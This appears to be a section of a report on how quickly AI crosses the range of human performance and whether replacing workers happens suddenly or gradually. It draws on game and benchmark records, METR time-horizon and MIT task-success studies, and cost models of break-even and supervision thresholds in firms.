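The best records of how long AI took to cross the human range come from games. Computers reached a beginner's chess rating of about 800 in 1957 and passed the best human rating in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In the board game Go, programs were better than beginners by 1987 and reached the top of the human range in 2017 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). English draughts took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), although the dates are uncertain and the program that became champion in 1994 never beat the best player, who withdrew because of illness. StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about 21 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

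Outside games, the records are thinner and less consistent:

| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the best player | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner to roughly level with the best player | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to better than the best player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | just below specialists to level with them | about 20 |
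| Recognising images | untrained person to trained person | 3 |

A range that takes thirty or fifty years to cross is too wide to support the threshold argument. But these times run from beginner to champion, and employers do not usually hire beginners. The chess study puts professional level at a rating of about 2200, compared with 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the top-rated human in 2006. Computers gained about 43 points a year on average, so if progress had been even, they would have taken about 15 years to get from the bottom of the professional range to the top. That is still a long time, but it would fit within a professional player's career.

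It is also hard to say when a machine has overtaken people, even in chess, which has exact ratings. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a match in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best human. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* lists several more stages. In 1986 computers were clearly weaker than masters but could sometimes surprise them with a move. In 1991 a program on a home computer could compete with a strong amateur. By 2006 computers always won, but a human partner could still improve a computer's play for perhaps another ten years, until around 2016, though Arbital is not certain of that date.

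The eye-disease case shows that even one narrow task may involve several crossings. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares algorithms with specialists who look for damage in photographs of the eye. On average, the specialists correctly identified 82 percent of the diseased eyes and 95 percent of the healthy ones. The first algorithm, in 1996, correctly identified 88 percent of the diseased eyes but only 84 percent of the healthy ones, so it was already better at finding disease but raised more than three times as many false alarms per healthy eye. Johnson says that catching up took around ten years, but the dates on her page run from 1996 to 2016, when an algorithm from Google matched eight specialists.

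Image recognition is the best evidence for a narrow range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which each entrant gets five guesses at what a picture shows. The best program's error rate was 15.3 percent in 2012, better than an untrained person's, and 4.5 percent in 2015, slightly better than a trained person's. However, the untrained level came from five volunteers, whose error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent, and the trained level came from the better of two expert annotators. Since hardly anyone practises sorting these pictures, nobody knows how well a really talented person could do.

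AI Impacts adds that board games may be unusual, because people get so much better at them with training. Another reason to expect shorter crossings now is that, as the first section described, AI capability has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. All else equal, doubling the rate of progress halves the time AI takes to cross a human range of a given width.

### Crossings in 2025 and 2026

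Recent results look more like image recognition than chess. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model scored 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

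The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. The rise to 99.9 percent since July therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. On the standard harness, the best score rose from almost zero to nearly two-thirds in about six months, but had not reached the human figure.

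FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent fourteen months later. The first score was on 50 problems and the second on 43, because Epoch AI had issued a corrected version in between. The update dealt with errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). A correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong, so the early scores may have been somewhat too low, but the errors are very unlikely to explain most of the rise.

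These results are not directly comparable with chess ratings. A chess rating covers everyone from beginners to the world champion, whereas most people would probably score zero on Tier 4. A model that solved one problem in twenty had already overtaken nearly everyone, so later gains could only take it past a small number of specialists. On ARC-AGI-3, the human figure of 100 percent doesn't show how much individuals differ. Difficult tests also have a selection effect, because their designers choose problems that current models fail. Scores then start near zero and can rise steeply as soon as models reach that level of difficulty, even if the models had been improving steadily for years.

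Still, the speed is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always needs decades to cross the range of human ability. Yudkowsky and Bostrom look closer to right about some well-defined intellectual problems in 2026 than they did about board games. Whether this makes the human-competition threshold sharp depends on how much paid work resembles those problems.

A benchmark leaves out much of what an employer would want to know. Its problems are already defined and have checkable answers. It compares a system with people working under the test's rules, rather than with people who have their usual tools and colleagues or who use an AI system themselves. A high average can also hide peculiar weaknesses. Arbital notes that a system may be far stronger than any person and still make mistakes that a person can see, and amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting such a blind spot. An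 accounting firm would care a great deal about these mistakes, since it might have to pay for them. The share of ordinary workplace tasks that a system completes to an acceptable standard is therefore a better guide to when it can compete with people than the date it overtakes them on a test.

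## Do success rates on real work rise suddenly or gradually?

Suppose AI can write a usable reply to 10 of every 100 letters an insurance office receives. The office faces something like a threshold if that number rises to 90 within a year, but not if the rise takes ten years.

### How success falls with length

Researchers often sort tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, because AI models tend to fail more often on longer tasks. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that stays between 0 and 100 percent. The curve becomes a straight line if success is expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

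ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(task length).

Here p is the success rate, a sets the height of the curve, and b is the slope, or the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50 percent success, 2.2 to 90 percent, and −2.2 to 10 percent.

If a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and the slope is −1.08, it succeeds at 75 percent of six-minute tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks. If the slope is −0.27, the figures are 57 and 43 percent. Suppose a better model succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks. On the steep curve, the success rate on those tasks doubles from 25 to 50 percent. On the flat curve, it rises from 43 to 50 percent, which few employers would notice.

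*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls the steep pattern a "crashing wave" and the flat one a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, so the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves more gradually at short and long tasks alike.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

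The researchers, most of them at MIT FutureTech, tested which pattern fits ordinary work using tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, 63 percent of the catalogue. The results cover 6,648 of these tasks, with one or two written examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41, all released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then gave more than 60,000 ratings, without being told that AI had written the answers.

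The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would view it. A score of 1 to 3 means somebody would have to redo most of the work, and 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use as it is, an 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better than that. The main results count 7 or more as success, which the models achieved 60 percent of the time. Half of the answers scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

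A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower (a slope of −0.27). Newer models did better than older ones by a similar amount at every task length.

The success rate of each period's best models on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if this trend continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task, and 78 to 91 percent for work better than an average person's.

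The slope varied between job families, as this selection shows:

| Job family | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Legal | 49.8% | not clearly different from zero |
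| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | not clearly different from zero |

The high figure for repair work covers tasks with a written component, such as explaining a fault, and does not measure success at manual repairs. The researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero in half of the 22 families, but some of these had few ratings. Legal work had only 600, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate slope.

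### What a short written answer leaves out

Each prompt gave the model all the information it needed in about 150 words, and the model had to reply in at most 700 words. It had no files or colleagues to consult. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks and made the curve steeper.

The self-contained prompts may have had the opposite effect, making the curve look flatter than it is in an office. A lawyer might need ten hours for a dispute because she spends nine of them finding documents and questioning her client. A prompt that includes everything she found removes those nine hours of work, and perhaps most of the difficulty. Raters may also miss more mistakes in complicated work than in simple work, which would flatten the curve too.

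The sample also leaves out much of the work at which AI was hopeless, because GPT-4 kept only tasks in which a language model looked useful. At the start of the trend, predicted success ranged only from 44 percent on very long tasks to 67 percent on very short ones. The study therefore observed the middle of the curve and extrapolated to the ends, without following any broad group of tasks from 10 to 90 percent.

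The raters also saw only AI answers. Nobody knows how often a manager would accept a person's first draft without edits, so we can't tell from a success rate of 70 percent whether AI has overtaken the people who do the job.

### Why software tasks give a steeper curve

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, finds that task length has a much stronger effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with their own method, they got a slope of −1.08, four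 times as steep as the slope in their own data.

They considered several possible reasons for the gap. METR's collection includes tasks of a few seconds, which almost any model passes, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changed the slope to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long their tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Combining 41 models could have produced a flat curve from many steep ones, but most of the individual curves were also flat.

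Mertens and colleagues think the more likely explanation is a difference in the tasks. METR mostly uses software and research problems with definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, whereas office tasks often have many acceptable answers. In their mathematical model, the curve is steep when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another.

In the MIT study's own table, computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only −0.29, so METR's choice of software can't fully explain the gap. The gap probably has more to do with how METR sets and scores its tasks. A METR task may require a long series of actions that ends in an automatic check, while the models in the MIT study only had to write a page of text. METR's tasks are not especially realistic either. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, including that the tasks involve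 no other agents and that most mistakes have only minor consequences.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offer another reading of MIT's flat curve, which is that a task's length is a poor predictor of success on ordinary work. The ratings support this, since knowing a task's length barely helps predict whether an answer will pass. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, mentions a similarly puzzling finding by OpenAI that the price of a software job did not predict whether a model could do it.

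If Nguyen and Fithian are right, some office tasks may be far harder for AI than others for reasons other than length. AI could then be suddenly mastering easy tasks first and harder ones later, without this showing up on a graph of success rate against task length. The MIT study is good evidence that AI does not master all one-hour tasks one year and all ten-hour tasks the next, but weaker evidence that success on individual tasks doesn't rise suddenly.

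### From 10 to 90 percent

An employer cares less about the slope across lengths than about how fast success rises over time at a given length. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes the log-odds from −2.197 to +2.197, a rise of 4.39, so

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 ÷ yearly rise in log-odds.

On the MIT trend, the success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent in five quarters, which added 0.44 to the log-odds, or 0.35 a year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 12 years. The fitted trend for the best models is slightly faster, at 0.41 a year, so the same rise takes just under 11 years.

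If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, which is 0.90 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Multiplying that by the slope of 1.08 gives a rise of 0.98 a year, so the same change in success rate takes four and a half years.

| Tasks | Slope | Doubling time | Yearly rise in log-odds | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, best models | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 10.7 |
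| METR, trend since 2019 | −1.08 | 7 months | 0.56 | 7.9 |
| METR, recent trend | −1.08 | 4 months | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The MIT tasks have the shortest doubling time and the slowest rise in success. Both can be true because success barely falls as tasks get longer, so even a tiny improvement greatly extends the length at which a model reaches a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. An employer who hears that AI can handle tasks twice as long learns little without also knowing how steeply success falls with task length.

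The METR figure depends heavily on how one fits the curve. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR scored Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Those figures imply a slope of roughly −2, which would cut the four and a half years to a little over two.

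Even so, none of these estimates implies a sudden jump. At their fastest, success rates rise by about 24 percentage points a year on the recent METR trend and about 10 on the MIT trend. A firm that tests AI every year would have warning of either rise, but one that found AI useless and didn't test it again for four years could be badly surprised by the METR trend.

### Employers who need 98 percent

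Success rises fastest in the middle of the curve, but many employers have no use for a system with a middling success rate. METR's note on its limits estimates that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

On the MIT study's fitted trend, the best models would have reached a 50 percent success rate on hour-and-a-half tasks around the middle of 2023, and they would reach 90 percent in late 2028 and 98 percent in late 2032. A company that wants ideas for slogans, and can throw away the bad ones, may have found AI useful in 2023, but one that sends out safety instructions would wait nine years longer for a 98 percent success rate.

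The two companies would also disagree about the pace. Near 50 percent, success rises by about ten percentage points a year, while near 98 percent it rises by less than one. The second company's failures would still be falling by about a third every year, but if it looked only at its success rate, it might conclude that progress had stalled.

On METR's slope, AI's success rate at tasks of a given length would take four years to rise from 50 to 98 percent if the length of task it can complete keeps doubling at the recent pace. A model that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks would succeed 98 percent of the time only at tasks of about 14 seconds. The 14-second figure should not be taken literally, because it comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR's whole collection had 228 tasks. To measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time, METR estimates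 that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones.

There is better evidence at 80 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools. At Google, they did so at tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but Naam argues that this is not enough to explain the gap.

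### The limits of METR's scale

METR's tasks have also been getting too easy to measure the best models well. No task in the collection it used until November 2026 was longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems and METR had little left with which to set an upper bound. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend.

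METR researchers published a new version that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If that is correct, the 16-hour limit came from the old collection of tasks, and progress on tasks with checkable answers has not slowed. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

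A model's time horizon can also jump when its capability improves only slightly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. Nobody knows whether there are similar ranges among tasks that take weeks, where difficulty barely changes with length. Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four models that fit the existing results equally well but give very different forecasts.

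### When a pass mark creates the jump

Both METR and the MIT researchers turn the quality of an answer into a pass or a fail, which can make smooth progress look abrupt. Suppose a model checks invoices with 20 lines each, and an invoice passes only if every line is right. If the model gets 90 percent of lines right, and its errors are independent, about 12 percent of invoices pass. If its accuracy per line rises to 95 percent, about 36 percent of invoices pass, and at 99 percent accuracy, about 82 percent pass. An improvement of nine percentage points in accuracy per line therefore raises the pass rate by about 70 points.

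The share of answers that pass a fixed mark rises more gradually when the answers vary in quality. The MIT ratings averaged 6.9, just below the cut-off of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, raising every answer by half a point increases the share that pass by only about ten percentage points. If all the answers had been almost equally good, the same increase could have raised the share from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent.

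Success rates on individual tasks seem to change abruptly. METR has each model try the same task several times, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases the model either passed every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. METR also lists six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always solve. Its successor, Opus 4.6, went from 0 to 100 percent on one of them and from 0 to 83 percent on another, but stayed at 0 on a third. Six tasks is a very small sample, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at the kind of problem most of them posed. The scores also do not show how close Opus 4.5 had come to passing.

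The average success rate can still rise smoothly, because different tasks switch from failure to success at different times. An insurer whose claims are all different will see a success rate close to that average, but a laboratory that needs the same narrow problem solved every day may find that one model always fails and the next always succeeds.

METR has tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR compares their improvements with those people achieve for the same money. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent. A pass mark of 5 percent would have hidden this difference, because all four models would have scored zero.

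Whether a jump in the pass rate matters to an employer depends on how useful the failed answers are. An invoice with one wrong line may be useless if nobody knows which line it is. In the MIT study, however, at least nine in ten answers scored 4 or more. About 30 percent of all answers therefore counted as failures even though the raters thought them useful after editing. An employer who has someone to edit those answers can benefit from them long before the model passes on its own.

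## One task: when a machine replaces a person, what jumps and what does not

An employer who has someone to check and repair an AI system's work can calculate how reliable the system must be before it is worth using. Suppose a person does a task for h dollars. The AI system attempts it for c, and somebody checks the result for v. If the attempt has failed, a person does the task again from the beginning, for another h. With a success rate of p, the average cost of using AI is

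c + v + (1 − p) × h,

which is less than h when

p > (c + v) ÷ h.

A tax firm might pay $100 for a person to prepare a return, $5 for an AI to attempt one and $15 to check the attempt. The firm breaks even on using the AI when 20 percent of attempts succeed (20 ÷ 100). At that rate, it spends $20 on every return and another $100 on the four in five that a person still has to do, so the average is $100, the same as before. Each further percentage point saves $1 a return, so the firm saves $1 a return at 21 percent and $40 at 60 percent.

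If attempts and checks are cheap enough, a firm can break even with an AI system that gets four out of five tax returns wrong, though the system is far worse than any competent accountant. The break-even point can therefore be far below the point where AI overtakes people, which is where the human-competition argument puts the threshold.

At a 19 percent success rate the firm gives AI no returns, and at 21 percent it gives AI all of them, so the choice of worker jumps. The saving starts at zero and grows steadily as the success rate rises, so net value has a kink but no jump. The amount of human work hardly changes at first. People did $100 of work on each return before the switch, and just after it they do $95, with $15 for checking and $80 for redoing failures. The other $5 goes to the AI supplier.

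The 20 percent figure holds only if the checker catches every failure. Suppose the checker misses one in ten, and each miss costs the firm $1,100 in penalties and compensation. The average failure then costs $200 instead of $100, which triples the break-even point to 60 percent. A firm with careless checkers may therefore be right to reject a system that a rival with more careful checkers uses profitably.

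The firm could also let the AI system retry until a return passes the check, at an average cost of (c + v) ÷ p. The break-even point is still 20 percent, but at 50 percent success a return costs $40 instead of $70. This works only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. In METR's tests, models usually passed a given task every time or failed it every time, so retrying may help much less.

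### The Substitution Principle

In July 2026, Bonny Banerjee, an independent scholar, and Shreya Singh of the Chennai Mathematical Institute published *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, which contains a set of theorems about the jump from people to AI doing the work. They predict that firms will hardly use AI for a task until the cost of using it falls below a threshold, and will then adopt it rapidly. They expect layoffs to cluster around improvements in AI and sudden falls in its cost or risk.

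For one task, the mathematics is short. Let q be the share of the work that AI does, H the cost of giving all of it to a person, and A the cost of giving all of it to AI. Both costs include an allowance for risk, which for AI covers errors, legal liability and damage to the firm's reputation. The total cost is

(1 − q) × H + q × A.

Moving a small share d of the work from the person to AI changes the total cost by d × (A − H). If AI is cheaper, every such move saves money, so the firm should give AI all of the work. If AI is more expensive, the firm should give it none. The best share for AI therefore jumps from zero to 100 percent as soon as A drops below H.

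Another of their theorems shows that the lowest possible total cost is the lower of H and A. It stays at H until A drops below H, then falls with A. The theorems therefore predict that the worker changes abruptly while the cost changes smoothly, as in the tax example.

Banerjee and Singh point out that the abrupt change depends on costs being proportional to the share of work. Suppose a firm has 100 returns a day, and AI costs $61 for the easiest, $62 for the next, and so on up to $160. If a person costs $100 for any of them, the firm should give AI about 40 returns. Each time AI gets a dollar cheaper for every return, the firm should give it one more, so the handover is gradual even within a single firm.

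The paper also concludes that "workforce composition changes not gradually but via discrete jumps", which goes further than its result for one task. A workforce does many tasks, and if the costs of people and machines cross on different dates for different tasks, the overall composition can change gradually. The paper does not test its prediction against adoption data, and it presents the model as a guide to what firms should do to minimise cost, rather than a description of what they do.

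One of their extensions explains why the crossing itself could take longer. When the person and the AI system cost nearly the same, a little retraining or redesign can decide which of them gets the work. Both sides then have the strongest incentive to invest, so workers may hold AI off for a while just when it is about to become cheaper.

### So-so automation

A firm that has only just passed its break-even point needs fewer hours of human work but gains almost nothing. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies with this effect "so-so". They argue in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that automation always reduces labour's share of the value a business adds and may reduce demand for workers even when it raises productivity.

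Automation displaces workers from a task, but it can also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining work. Firms may also create new tasks that people do better than machines. A machine only slightly better than the worker still displaces that worker, but it hardly lowers the product's price.

Suppose the tax firm prepares 100 returns a day, charges exactly what they cost, and gets four times as many customers whenever the price halves. Before it uses AI, it pays for $10,000 of human work a day. If the AI succeeds on 21 percent of returns, the price falls by only 1 percent and the firm prepares two more returns a day, so human work falls to about $9,600. If the AI succeeds on 70 percent, a return costs $50 and the firm prepares 400 a day. Each needs $45 of human work, for a total of $18,000, which is 80 percent more than before the firm used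 AI. If demand responded less strongly to price, even this better system could reduce the amount of human work.

Acemoglu's examples include self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone menus. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, he says that such devices "just reduce [firms'] costs a little bit but don't increase productivity by much". Part of the saving at a self-checkout comes from moving the work to customers, who don't get paid for it.

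The unpaid work can make net value drop suddenly when a firm switches to AI. Suppose the tax firm's AI system makes each client spend $5 worth of time answering questions that an accountant would have settled without asking. At a 21 percent success rate, the firm saves $1 a return, so it switches. The firm and its clients together are immediately $4 a return worse off.

Acemoglu also includes some automation that is unprofitable even for the firm. MIT Sloan reports his example of Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. In this report's terms, Tesla switched to machines before the break-even point.

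### Dropping the check

At 98 percent success, the tax firm still pays somebody to check every return, although 49 in 50 are right. Eventually the check costs more than it saves. If an uncaught failure costs L, the average cost without checking is c + (1 − p) × L. This is lower than the cost with checking when

p > 1 − v ÷ (L − h).

With L at $1,100, the firm should stop checking above 98.5 percent, which is its supervision threshold.

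| Success rate | Cost with a check | Cost without a check | Cheapest choice | Human work per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110 | $995 | person | $100 |
| 21% | $99 | $874 | AI with a check | $94 |
| 60% | $60 | $445 | AI with a check | $55 |
| 98% | $22 | $27 | AI with a check | $17 |
| 98.5% | $21.50 | $21.50 | either form of AI | $16.50 or none |
| 99% | $21 | $16 | AI alone | none |
| 100% | $20 | $5 | AI alone | none |

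The cost per return is $21.50 on both sides of the threshold, but spending on human work falls from $16.50 to zero. The firm now spends that $16.50 on the damage from failures nobody catches. Net value has another, much sharper kink here, because each further percentage point saves $11 instead of $1.

For the people who do this work, the supervision threshold can matter far more than the break-even point. If demand responds to price as in the last example, the firm prepares about 2,160 returns a day at a 98.5 percent success rate and pays for about $35,700 of human work, over three times as much as before it used AI. A slight further improvement in the success rate eliminates all of that work without changing the price. Workers who looked only at employment would have had no warning of this loss.

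When checking a task costs almost as much as doing it, a firm may go straight from a person to unchecked AI. If a check cost $95, AI with checking could never save money, because the attempt and the check alone would cost $100. The firm would keep its accountants until unchecked AI became cheaper, at a success rate of 91.4 percent. Spending on human work would then fall from $100 a return to nothing in one step, but the firm's saving would again start at zero.

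### Why output can jump

So far the firm has been able to hire as many checkers as it likes. Suppose instead that it is the month before the filing deadline and nobody qualified is looking for work. The firm's staff can do $1,650 of work a day. It charges $60 a return and could find 1,000 customers a day.

At 95 percent success, each checked return takes $20 of staff time, and the firm can prepare only about 82 a day. An unchecked return costs $5 for the attempt and an average of $55 for failures, which equals the $60 the customer pays. Just above 95 percent, the firm should therefore accept all the other customers and leave their returns unchecked, which makes output jump from 82 returns a day to 1,000. The extra returns earn almost nothing at first, so profit doesn't jump, but it rises steeply, from about $2,900 a day at 95 percent to about $13,200 at 96 percent. Because checkers are scarce,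 leaving some work unchecked becomes worthwhile well before 98.5 percent.

The economist Luis Garicano, who studies how organisations divide work between experts and less skilled staff, makes a similar argument for whole professions. In an interview with Epoch AI, he says that as long as AI needs supervision, "the bottleneck is the human". A lawyer with an AI assistant works a little faster, but still has limited hours. Garicano expects "a discrete jump" when AI can do the lawyer's job alone. He thinks that until then, people could easily believe that nothing much is happening.

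*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) sets out the reasoning in a small model. Tasks vary in difficulty, people and AI systems differ in how many they can solve, and whoever fails can pass the task to somebody more knowledgeable. Suppose there is more computing power than tasks to use it on. If every task still requires a human act, such as a judgement or a signature, people's time is the scarce input and all the income goes to them. If AI can attempt tasks alone, everyone who knows less than the AI system loses their job, and most of the income goes to whoever controls the supply of tasks. People who know more than the system stay on to handle what it can't solve.

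The model builds on *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which finds that output is higher when AI can work autonomously than when it can only assist people, but that different people gain in each case. Garicano thinks this distinction helps explain why AI assistants made junior customer-support agents more productive in a field study, while payroll data show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. An AI assistant may help a worker for years and then replace them.

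This account of who gets paid in each situation is convincing, but it compares a world in which AI is autonomous with one in which it isn't. It does not show that the change between them happens overnight. In the tax example, AI becomes autonomous when its steadily rising success rate passes a certain level, which depends on the cost of a mistake.

Garicano allows for this. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he says that the autonomy threshold is higher for messier work, in which many tasks and relationships are tangled together. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* reports Garicano's view that AI is already crossing this threshold for single tasks that are easy to verify, such as writing a well-specified piece of code or drafting a routine contract clause. His claim about messy work mostly fits the formula for the supervision threshold, since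 mistakes in such work probably cost more. But messy work is also harder to check, and the higher cost of checking is a reason to stop sooner.

Garicano gives radiology as an example of a profession still below the threshold. By 2017 an AI model had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. He attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which keep a person involved in every scan.

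### What can make net value jump

The firm's net value has had kinks rather than jumps in these examples because the firm could always choose between a person and AI, and it switched when the two cost the same. If neither cost jumps, the lower of the two doesn't jump either. The firm's net value can jump only if something keeps the firm from switching when the costs are equal, and that obstacle later disappears.

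The law can cause a jump. If only a qualified accountant may prepare a tax return, AI saves the firm nothing, whether its success rate is 20 percent or 90 percent. If parliament repeals the rule when AI has reached 90 percent, the firm immediately saves $70 a return. Garicano expects lawyers and doctors to seek this kind of protection through their professional bodies, such as a law against selling a house without a lawyer's signature. Banerjee and Singh predict that adoption will spike when a regulator approves a system, as when the US Food and Drug Administration clears an AI tool for diagnosis. The jump is largest when approval comes long after the system became good enough to use.

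Not knowing the machine's success rate has a similar effect. A firm may keep checking every return even when the machine gets 99.5 percent of them right, because it has seen too few failures to measure the rate accurately. When it stops checking, its cost falls from $20.50 to $10.50 a return.

Fixed costs complicate this. Suppose connecting AI to its records costs the tax firm $600,000, and the firm expects to prepare 20,000 returns before it has to replace the system. That adds $30 a return and raises the break-even point from 20 to 50 percent. When the firm switches at that point, its running cost drops at once from $100 to $70 a return, which looks like a jump in the annual accounts. But over the life of the system, the saving only pays back the $600,000, so net value still starts from zero.

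The firm's saving would jump if the fixed cost disappeared. If a software company released a standard connection that cost almost nothing, a firm whose AI was at 49 percent would immediately save $29 a return. The saving also jumps when a firm that has paid to connect its records for one task finds it can use the connection for twenty others. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) likewise finds that standard interfaces lead firms to reorganise work in discrete steps.

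Employers may also be unable to hire part of a person. Suppose a small hotel pays a night clerk $200 a shift. AI could take the calls and bookings for $40 a night, but somebody has to check the guests' passports, so the hotel would still need the clerk and would save nothing. If a passport scanner then comes on the market for $10 a night, the hotel can replace the clerk and immediately save $150 a night. The jump is this large because the scanner arrives at a price well below the most the hotel would have paid. If the price had fallen gradually from $1,000 a night, the hotel would have bought the scanner at about $160 and saved almost nothing at first.

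A call centre with 200 clerks can cut them one at a time, and each cut is only half a percent of its staff. The hotel might also avoid the problem by paying a clerk elsewhere a small fee to check passports by video. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on the cost of splitting off tasks like this, because employers pay for jobs rather than tasks.

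Gans finds that, as long as the number of jobs stays the same, smooth progress in AI moves tasks between workers much faster than moving them saves money. He describes the movement of tasks as a first-order effect and the saving from redrawing jobs as a second-order one. Roughly, if a small improvement moves 1 percent of the tasks, moving them may save closer to 0.01 percent. The tasks that move are those for which the old and new arrangements cost nearly the same. Larger changes come when a firm can remove a whole job.

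### When the price of AI changes

AI can reach a break-even point without improving, if it gets cheaper. Rearranging the rule gives the most a firm should pay for an attempt:

c < p × h − v.

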